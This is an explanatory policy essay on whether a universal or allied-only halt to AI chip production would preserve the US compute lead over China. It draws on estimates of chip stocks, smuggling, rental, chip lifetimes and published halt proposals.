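# Would a Halt to AI Chip Production Lock In the US Lead over China?

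## The argument that a chip production halt favors the United States

In debates about pausing advanced AI, a production halt means stopping the manufacture of new AI accelerators, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Existing chips would stay in use. Some people who want to slow or stop AI development favor a halt because a few companies, most of them in the United States and allied countries, control the chipmaking steps that are hardest to copy. But the United States and its allies also hold most of the existing chips. According to the lock-in argument, a halt might therefore preserve their lead over China and give China a reason to refuse it.

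In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, while US officials insisted on staying ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw little difference between the two positions and said both aimed to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts were discussing a slowdown of AI in general. How far their suspicion applies to a halt in chip production, which is a narrower measure, depends on what the halt stops.

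### Chips, fabs and the supply chain

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common as of mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and used roughly as much power as an average American home. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power, or "compute". The largest data centers in 2025 held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and training a leading model took months on a cluster that size.

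Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for AI chips. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that when hundreds of small chips replace one H100, communication delays and memory shortages waste most of their nominal power. The largest successful training run on scattered hardware had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. A government could therefore halt AI chip production without restricting phones and laptops, at least while that gap persists.

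Factories called fabs make the chips. Nvidia designs its processors but outsources their production, mostly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, puts TSMC's share of modern AI chips at roughly 90% and the price of a modern fab at $10 billion to $20 billion. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Each machine weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

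This concentration drew attention well before the current boom. The writer Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay with many figures from around 2012, that states could delay brain emulation (running a simulated human brain on a computer) by regulating the few fabs at the center of the industry.

China is the main exception to this choke point. Export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, but its leading foundry, SMIC, makes AI chips with older equipment that uses deep ultraviolet light. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*, SMIC was also developing a finer process that, though much more expensive than TSMC's, could let Huawei make near-frontier accelerators at scale. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling any more machines, SMIC would still make chips with the ones it has. An allied-only halt would therefore leave Chinese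 fabs working, while a universal halt would bind them along with those of the United States and its allies.

### What a production halt is not

A production halt stops the flow of new chips that fabs add each year but does not affect the stock of existing chips. Several better-known policies have other targets.

Export controls restrict who may buy chips, so fabs can keep running at full capacity while the controls steer their output away from China. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for extending such controls to chipmaking equipment, because chips need replacing every few years and a smuggled chip has a limited life. A broader control on equipment would not amount to a halt either. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed reserving ASML's most advanced machines for organizations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely, and buyers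 who met those conditions could keep building fabs. Van Gerven criticized the proposal in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (July 2026).

A data-center moratorium restricts buildings and electricity. The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* describes a coarse version in which the United States and China would negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of data centers each may add. Chip production could continue under such a cap, and since newer chips do more work per watt, owners could increase their compute by replacing old processors in the permitted buildings.

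A training ceiling limits the computation used to train any one model. The most complete draft of such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, by the paper's estimate. Fabs would keep producing chips, inspectors would track each new one, and any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility.

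A ceiling on each model has a built-in leveling effect that a production halt lacks, which matters for the lock-in argument. Under a ceiling, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival faces the same limit on each model, though it can still train more models and serve more users. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the costs of their plan.

Under Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would jointly control chip production instead of halting it. They would send all new chips to data centers that both sides can audit and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in step. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reports the group's view that China might accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. A halt is less attractive to China than a tie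 because it would leave China behind.

### Two proposals for a halt

Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, argued for a halt in February 2026 in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a draft posted for criticism ahead of an op-ed. Harpaz proposes stopping all production and sale of new AI accelerators bound for data-center training clusters. The argument starts with open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Open models trail the best closed models by between three and 18 months, and researchers have stripped the safety training from one of them in under an hour for less than $2.50. Harpaz argues that safety work at the leading companies therefore gains little time, and that hardware is the only thing left to restrict because software spreads freely.

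Existing chips would keep working under this plan, so cloud services and safety research would continue. Harpaz thinks the installed hardware is enough for years of safety research. The halt would still cost trillions of dollars, partly because weather modeling, medical imaging and other scientific work use the same processors. Harpaz expects it to stop training runs from growing and to strengthen governments' negotiating position. Open-source developers, who have to buy or rent new capacity, would suffer more than the large laboratories that already own clusters, and Harpaz welcomes this as "exactly the dynamic we want." The lock-in argument applies the same reasoning to countries, holding that a halt favors those that bought chips early.

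Harpaz relies on export controls on EUV equipment and agreements covering chip fabrication to enforce the halt. The controls give strong leverage over TSMC but almost none over SMIC's existing lines, so extending the halt to China would require Beijing's consent or much harsher pressure, such as cutting off service for older lithography machines. Harpaz concedes that China might refuse, and says that if it then raced toward superintelligence alone, the situation "may favor confrontation," possibly military. A later restart would be gradual and require better ways of understanding what models do internally, weights that resist tampering, and international agreements with monitoring.

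The other proposal is part of a larger plan in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published as an online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want to prevent superintelligence for decades, and they think this requires stopping almost all AI research and development because nobody knows which advance would be fatal. Their measures, which they call first drafts, cover three inputs to AI progress: chip production, chip use, and research into better algorithms.

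Yudkowsky and Soares would end the production of new AI chips everywhere. They think a small number of inspectors at key suppliers could detect a secret supply chain, since a rival to the present one would probably take over a decade to build. Fabs could keep making phone processors and other ordinary chips, with checks to ensure the same lines made no AI chips. Existing AI chips could run existing models such as ChatGPT, but inspectors with physical access would have to confirm that nobody was using the chips to develop new models. Governments would also outlaw some kinds of experiments and the publication of certain AI research.

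The two plans differ on whether a state could hide a data center. Harpaz considers data centers easy to conceal and fabs nearly impossible to conceal, which is why that plan focuses on production. Yudkowsky and Soares think large data centers are also conspicuous, because satellites can detect the buildings and their heat, and the power has to be delivered somehow. They estimate that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators in a bunker under a mountain would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and that 200,000 chips would take 20. If they are right, governments could supervise existing chips as well as new production, and would not have to rely on a halt alone. If Harpaz is right, existing chips are largely beyond supervision, so the number in existence when the halt begins matters more.

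The methods for policing fabs are less controversial. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance to detect new fabs under construction, on-site inspection of existing ones, and restrictions on equipment and materials such as EUV machines and silicon wafers.

Neither Harpaz nor Yudkowsky and Soares would move existing chips from one country to another.

### The lock-in argument in five premises

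The argument applies to a universal halt, the kind that needs China's agreement. It runs as follows.

1. A halt fixes each side's stock of AI chips at its size on the day the halt begins.
2. That stock favors the United States and its allies.
3. The ratio between the two stocks still matters during a pause.
4. China expects to do better without a halt than with one.
5. No compensation available to the other side would change that.

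Therefore China refuses.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Whether a halt would fix the stocks depends on factors such as smuggling, hidden production and how long chips last. Who holds more chips can be settled by counting, but the compute ratio, US computing power for AI divided by China's, depends on whether one counts the chips that a country's companies own, the chips on its territory or the chips that its developers use. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the US advantage at roughly 10 to 1, weighting each country's stock of processors by their effectiveness.

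Premise 3 is that having more chips would still matter strategically even if nobody were allowed to build stronger AI. There are at least two reasons to think so. Chips would still run existing models, so a country with more of them could serve more customers, do more research and gain more influence. A country would also use its chips in a breakout, a rapid return to forbidden development by a state that leaves the agreement or cheats on it.

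In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the danger of breakout. In the model, a country that trails the leader advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader, though this spread fades away as the gap closes. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If that follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So relative compute helps determine how long each government has to notice cheating and respond.

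Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, which makes the advantage smaller than the raw chip ratio suggests. On that assumption, a country with ten times the chips of an equally advanced rival, and the same share of them in research, would progress about 3.2 times as fast. That is still a large advantage to concede to an untrusted adversary. Gan's numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real national capabilities. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, which a production halt would be meant to prevent.

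Premise 4 mixes a forecast with a question of strategy. The forecast is about production, and a hypothetical example shows why it could go either way. Suppose the American side has 10 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. A halt keeps the ratio at 10 to 1. Without one, if the American side adds 6 million in a year and China adds 1 million, the totals become 16 million and 2 million, and the ratio falls to 8 to 1. If the American side adds 14 million instead, the ratio rises to 12 to 1. A halt therefore protects the leader's ratio only if the leader's share of new chips would have been smaller than its share of existing ones. If it would have been larger, the halt protects the follower, and Harpaz thinks a freeze could suit China for this sort of reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei's output will shrink as a share of Nvidia's.

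The strategic part of the argument concerns what Beijing believes and wants. A government that feared uncontrolled AI enough might prefer a halt even if it expected to gain ground in chips. In Gan's game, a mutual pause leaves both countries better off because it lowers the risk of catastrophe and saves development costs, though a race is also a possible outcome. The conclusion therefore follows only if "do better" in premise 4 covers everything China cares about, including its safety, and not just how many chips it has relative to the United States.

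Premise 5 concerns bargaining strategy, though what the other side can credibly offer is partly a technical matter. It might offer shared access, which means use of the chips, or of models run on them, without possession of the chips. It might accept an equalizing allocation, which is a transfer, scrapping or production quota that moves the compute ratio toward an agreed figure. Some campaigners would go further and destroy existing chips altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to slow American development, with China verifying. China might also receive the previous generation of models, or a share of the gains from US growth.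 In this scenario, the side with few chips demands restraint that falls mostly on its rival, whereas under a production halt China would have to stop its own fabs too.

If China refuses, the halt would cover only the United States and its allies. Chinese fabs would keep adding to China's stock of AI chips while the American stock stopped growing, so the compute ratio would move in China's favor, even if slowly. Harpaz describes a halt that China does not join as "strategic disadvantage without safety benefit."

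## How AI chips are divided between the United States and China

Published estimates consistently support premise 2, that the existing stock of AI chips favors the United States and its allies. Estimates of the US advantage over China range from 5:1 to 12:1 or more. Much of the variation arises because some analysts count chips by owner, others by location and others by user.

### Chips by owner

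The main data on who owns AI chips come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and that their share had fallen over time. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly four times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

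These figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database. Epoch starts with chipmakers' revenue and uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders to assign the chips to buyers. It counts chips by owner, so the processors that Anthropic rents from Google count as Google's. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

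Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running because new chips take time to install. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were working if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. American companies' share had been growing, so a larger proportion of their chips were new. Counting only working chips would therefore probably lower the US advantage a little.

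Seventy-one percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 14.2 million, and the Memphis data centers of Elon Musk's xAI add about 550,000. American companies therefore owned nearly 15 million at the time, even without counting smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 tally that draws on Epoch's data, gives about 460,000 from legal imports and 700,000 from Huawei. On those figures, the ratio of American-owned to Chinese-owned chips is between 12 and 13 to 1.

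Most other estimates are somewhat lower. AI Frontiers, the source of the rough 10 to 1 figure, gave a likely range of 9 to 1 to 12 to 1, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9 to 1. ChinaTalk credits Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers with about 200,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch's ownership data omit. Adding these alone lowers the ratio to 11 to 1. Huawei's output is also disputed. The Trump administration estimated that the company could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

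### Chips by location

An older count of chips by location gives China a much larger share. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the computing performance of known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. But the known clusters held only a fraction of the world's chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Any missing American clusters would instead make the US lead look smaller than it is.

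Epoch's newer estimates, released in October 2026, combine customs records with figures for domestic production, so they do not depend on finding individual buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, the same figure the writer Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

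Customs records help show where AI chips go because companies package nearly all advanced ones in Taiwan, so most cross a border to reach their users. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but a smaller share of computing power because Chinese buyers depend more on less powerful chips.

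China's share is 10% in the customs data, nearly double its share in the ownership data. Smuggling could explain most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Adding the roughly 1.2 million from legal imports and Huawei brings China's total to about 1.9 million, or 9% of the world's stock.

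Analysts can check individual sites with satellite images. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The analysts used signs such as colored blurs over spinning cooling fans to judge whether a building was running, and estimated its power from the cooling equipment. Horinger's capacity equals about 4% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, so most Chinese chips are elsewhere, and the gap of about 14 to 1 between the two sites should not be read as a national ratio.

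### One stock, three ratios

A simplified version of the end-2025 figures shows how much the US lead depends on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. In this example, American companies own 15 million H100-equivalents, with 13 million in the United States and 2 million in data centers abroad. Chinese companies own 1.8 million, including smuggled chips, all in China. Chinese developers also rent 1 million of the American-owned chips abroad, and American developers use the other 14 million. The Chinese numbers are close to ChinaTalk's estimates, but the split of American-owned chips between the United States and other countries is an assumption.

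| What is counted | United States | China | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 15 million | 1.8 million | 8.3 to 1 |
| Chips located | 13 million | 1.8 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| Chips used | 14 million | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |

Rental lowers the ratio a lot because it moves a million chips from American to Chinese use. The real ratio by use may be even lower, since customers in Europe, India and elsewhere also rent from American clouds. If they used 2 million of the American-owned chips, the last ratio would fall to about 4 to 1.

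Whether to count chips by location or by use depends on the purpose. In a breakout, the US government could order American cloud companies to cut off Chinese customers, leaving China with the 1.8 million chips on its own territory. While an agreement lasted, Chinese companies could also serve customers and do research with rented chips, so the ratio by use would better reflect each country's commercial and scientific strength.

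### Rented, smuggled and licensed chips

US export rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they are barred from buying, including Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Nobody outside the cloud industry knows how many they rent, but ChinaTalk estimates that they have access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts with known projects, such as a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

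King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The lower end is based on rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper end is what remains of the world's 20 million after King subtracts chips sold to China, chips whose owners do not run cloud services, and chips that the leading American labs use. Chinese firms would reach the upper end only if they rented all the available capacity, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end.

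Better data may depend on legislation. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was debating in 2026, would extend export controls to remote use of chips. If the Commerce Department issued rules under the act, cloud companies would have to verify their customers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Chips rented abroad may also be less useful to Chinese developers than chips in China. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use them for large training runs, because of communication delays. This objection seems weak for a large cluster in one place, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other, not with computers in China. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

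Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then scaled that total up to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The combined 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because the authorities and journalists might have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the trade.

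Trade statistics support the view that smuggling is substantial. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Estimates of smuggling vary enough to change the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing power. If American companies own 15 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.2 million from legal imports and Huawei, the ratio is about 10 to 1 with Epoch's low estimate of smuggling, 8 to 1 with its median, and a little over 5 to 1 with its high estimate. Some smuggled chips may provide less computing power than their specifications suggest, since Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them.

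Licensed sales could shift the balance faster. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese customers, and a rule issued the next month capped those sales at half of US sales. AI Frontiers calculated that the cap could still allow China to buy 2 million chips. ChinaTalk treats an H200 as roughly one H100-equivalent, so 2 million would more than double the 1.8 million in the example above. The ratio by location would fall from about 7:1 to 3.4:1. CFR warned that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

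Sales on that scale do not seem to have happened by mid-2026. ChinaTalk reported in April that the H200 orders were stalled by unresolved regulatory issues, and King reported in May that licenses were capped at 75,000 chips per customer. The rise in the US share of new compute in the first half of the year also suggests that large deliveries had not begun.

Errors in the count could soon affect policy. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed allowing chip exports only while the United States has at least ten times China's compute. The estimates above are too uncertain for officials to be sure whether the United States meets that threshold.

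### Memory, networking and power

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, so the unit can be misleading. For example, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with export controls. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because each chip does relatively little arithmetic. But the H20 moves data to and from memory so quickly that ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

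Counting each H20 as a full H100 would raise China's stock in the example from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million and lower the ratio by location to about 4 to 1. This probably overstates the correction, because a fair comparison would rate American chips by the same standard. The adjustment still matters for a production halt, because existing chips would go on running finished models.

Other adjustments favor the United States. The H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China, matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has slower connections to other chips, so it is less suitable for large training runs. Measured by rated performance, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, but its chips may fall short of their ratings. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented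 and prone to bugs.

Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same computation. Huawei's Horinger site gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI had roughly 1.7 million from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 900 per megawatt. Horinger therefore uses nearly twice as much power per H100-equivalent, which makes Chinese compute more expensive to run but does not reduce the amount China has.

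### What the allies add

America's allies have a much larger share of AI chip production than of the chips themselves. In the May 2025 cluster count, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares. In the customs data, all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of compute, and some of that is in places such as Malaysia that are not US treaty allies. Even if all of it counted as allied, the ratio of US and allied compute to Chinese compute, by location, would be only about 9:1, compared with about 7:1 for the United States alone. American companies own some of the chips in these other countries.

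Planned projects could increase the share of AI chips held outside the two countries. Epoch's May 2025 list includes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea. For now, though, a halt would need allied cooperation mainly on fabs and chipmaking equipment.

### A range for the compute ratio

These totals go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, so by December 2026 it was probably at least twice the 20 million of December 2025. The ratio between the two countries' totals changes more slowly, because both have been adding chips.

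A reasonable range for the ratio of US to Chinese AI chips is between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1, whether chips are counted by owner or by location. The upper end leaves out smuggled chips, and including the median estimate of smuggling lowers the ownership ratio to about 8 to 1. When chips are counted by user, the best estimate is about 5 to 1, but ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese compute allows for a ratio between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1.

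## What a production halt would hold fixed and what would still change

The first premise of the lock-in argument is that a halt would fix each side's stock of AI chips. The third is that the ratio between the stocks would still matter during a pause. A halt could fix both stocks only if it covered Chinese fabs. Even then, smuggling, wear and better software would change what each side could do with its chips.

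### Whom the halt binds

Withholding EUV machines would not stop Chinese foundries, which use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but other restrictions could slow them. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to ban all exports of DUV immersion machines, the kind that advanced AI chips require, and to enforce its controls on high-bandwidth memory more strictly. Chinese chipmakers need this memory, which feeds data to the processor. If an allied-only halt also cut off the memory, it could reduce Chinese output without Beijing's consent, though probably not to zero.

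An allied-only halt would also end the supply of new Nvidia chips to China, legal or smuggled. China's stock could then grow only through its own fabs and used chips from abroad. Because Nvidia would be making no chips, the relevant comparison is between Chinese output and the chips that Americans already have. CFR's forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia is therefore of little use here.

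Suppose again that the American side holds 10 million H100-equivalents and China holds 1 million. Under a universal halt, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Under an allied-only halt, it falls at a speed that depends on Chinese production. If China's stock doubles every year, it reaches 10 million in about 3.3 years (2^3.3 ≈ 10). If China instead adds a constant 0.5 million a year, closing the 9 million gap takes 18 years. These figures are illustrative.

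| Years after the halt begins | Universal halt | Allied-only halt, China's stock doubles yearly | Allied-only halt, China adds 0.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 10 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

The ratio falls fastest at first because China starts from a small base. Even on the slow path, the American advantage halves in two years.

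### Would existing American data centers keep the lead?

Members of an online forum on AI risk argued about this in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for a moratorium on new data centers. One worried that the United States might slow down alone, just after provoking China into pursuing AI much more aggressively. Another suggested that the United States might already have enough data centers to stay ahead for "quite a while", even if it paused hardware unilaterally, but was unsure of the numbers. A third cited the mid-2025 estimate of a 5 to 1 US lead and guessed that the gap had grown since.

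With a US lead of 5 to 1, a Chinese stock that doubled every year would catch up in 2.3 years. Whether that is long enough depends on how much the halt delays advanced AI, which the forum's members also disagreed about. One thought the world already had enough chips for overwhelmingly superhuman AI, and expected a worldwide halt to chip production to multiply the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3. When a member of the AI Futures Project ran the group's forecasting model with no growth in compute after the start of 2027, the forecast arrival of AI that can automate coding moved from 2030 to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 instead moved the date only to March 2031, because the stock of chips was much larger by then.

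If those forecasts are roughly right, the American lead would be safer under a later halt, which would also delay American laboratories less. A halt in 2029 would delay them by about a year, and China probably could not catch up in chips in that time. A halt in 2027 would delay them by nine years. In the example above, China passes the allied stock after 3.3 years on the fast path. On the slow path, it has 5.5 million chips after nine years, more than half the allied total.

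### Unfinished chips and stockpiles

Even a universal halt would need a rule for chips that were partly made or not yet in use. Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which probably 4 to 8 million were not yet installed. A halt that applied only at the fab would let owners keep installing chips for months, while one that applied at the data center would leave them in warehouses. Allowing installation would probably raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing power a little, because a larger share of the American chips was new.

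An announced start date would also give both sides a reason to stockpile. The side with more fab capacity could make more finished chips before the halt, but the other side could buy chips abroad or store memory and other parts to assemble later. Inspectors would have the hardest time finding stocks that a government hid before the first count.

No government has yet had to prepare for an AI chip halt, but the hedge fund High-Flyer, from which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek emerged, is an example of how buying chips early can help. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the fund went from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and spent roughly $180 million on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the aim was to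 run larger experiments, not to prepare for a ban. A government that knew the date of a halt would have a stronger motive to buy chips early.

Negotiators could weaken that motive by counting chips as of a date before the talks became public and sealing or scrapping any excess. They would need a reliable count of past stocks, but the high estimate of smuggling into China is more than five times the low one, so the two sides could argue about the baseline for a long time.

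### How long existing chips last

If nobody makes replacements, the US and Chinese stocks will both shrink as chips fail. Published estimates of a chip's life vary widely, partly because some measure the years until it breaks and others the years until its owner wants a better one.

The shortest estimate of how long AI chips last, one to three years, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which quotes an unnamed Google architect whose identity the site could not verify. The blogger Goedecke doubts this estimate in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

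The best data on GPU lifetimes come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. Goedecke reads the data as showing that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years. Six-year survival there ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on position. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, the study behind these figures, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the machine shed heat. Current AI chips draw more power than Titan's did, so they may fail sooner. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual GPU failure rate of 9%.

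Titan's operators also faced a small version of a production halt. By early 2017 they had replaced about 8,500 GPUs, choosing those most likely to fail, but they could not replace the rest because Nvidia no longer made the part. Large jobs still crashed more often than in earlier years. A universal halt would put every data center in this position unless the agreement allowed one-for-one replacement.

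Chips would probably stay in commercial use longer during a halt. Epoch AI found that developers stopped using five modern chip designs for the largest training runs a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. They switched because better chips became available, which would not happen during a halt. Even with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on sale, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on its Hopper generation in December 2025, according to IFP.

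If 9% of chips were lost each year and none were repaired, 62% would remain after five years. If both sides lost chips at that rate, the US lead would stay at 10 to 1. If China lost 15% a year instead, the lead would grow to about 14 to 1 over the five years. Wear would probably favor the United States, since China's falling share of the world's chips suggests that its stock is older, and Nvidia would not service clusters built from smuggled chips.

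Wear has the opposite effect under an allied-only halt, because only China could replace broken chips. If both sides lost 9% of their chips a year and China made 0.5 million new ones a year, China would catch up in about 10 years instead of 18. Each side would then have only about 3.8 million chips.

### Resale and better software

A universal halt would make used chips more valuable. Until now, owners have expected prices to fall. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, reports that the rent for an H100 dropped from over $8 an hour to around $2.50. A financial analyst told the news agency AFP that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years because Nvidia keeps releasing faster ones. Without new releases, old chips would hold their value much better, and smugglers could earn more from each.

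Resale changes the ratio quickly because one side loses what the other gains. If 0.5 million chips moved from allied to Chinese owners in the example, the stocks would become 9.5 million and 1.5 million, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to 6.3 to 1. That is plausible, since it is less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Harpaz's proposal covers the production and sale of new accelerators, so it would need another rule for second-hand ones. Inspectors would also have to track chips already in use.

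Software would be harder to freeze than chip production. Better algorithms let developers train a given model with less computation, and better programs around a finished model let it do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues expect such improvements to continue under a limit on training, which is why their draft agreement also restricts some research. If both countries made the same improvements, their useful compute would grow by the same factor and the ratio between them would not change. But their improvements might differ, because the software for Chinese chips is less mature and so has more room to improve, while American researchers have more chips on which to test ideas.

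A universal halt would hold the number of chips roughly steady for a few years if inspectors could prevent smuggling and hidden stocks, but both sides' AI capabilities could still change.

### Running models at scale

During a halt, a country's chips would limit how many copies of an existing model it could run at once, so a country with ten times the chips could do about ten times as much work. If the United States had that advantage over China, the gap per person would be closer to 40 to 1, because China has about four times as many people.

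American officials already treat this capacity as a strategic asset. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which IFP quotes, described advanced compute as "enabling both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities." In cyber operations, for instance, a government with more chips could run more copies of a model to search for software flaws, either to attack a rival or to repair its own systems.

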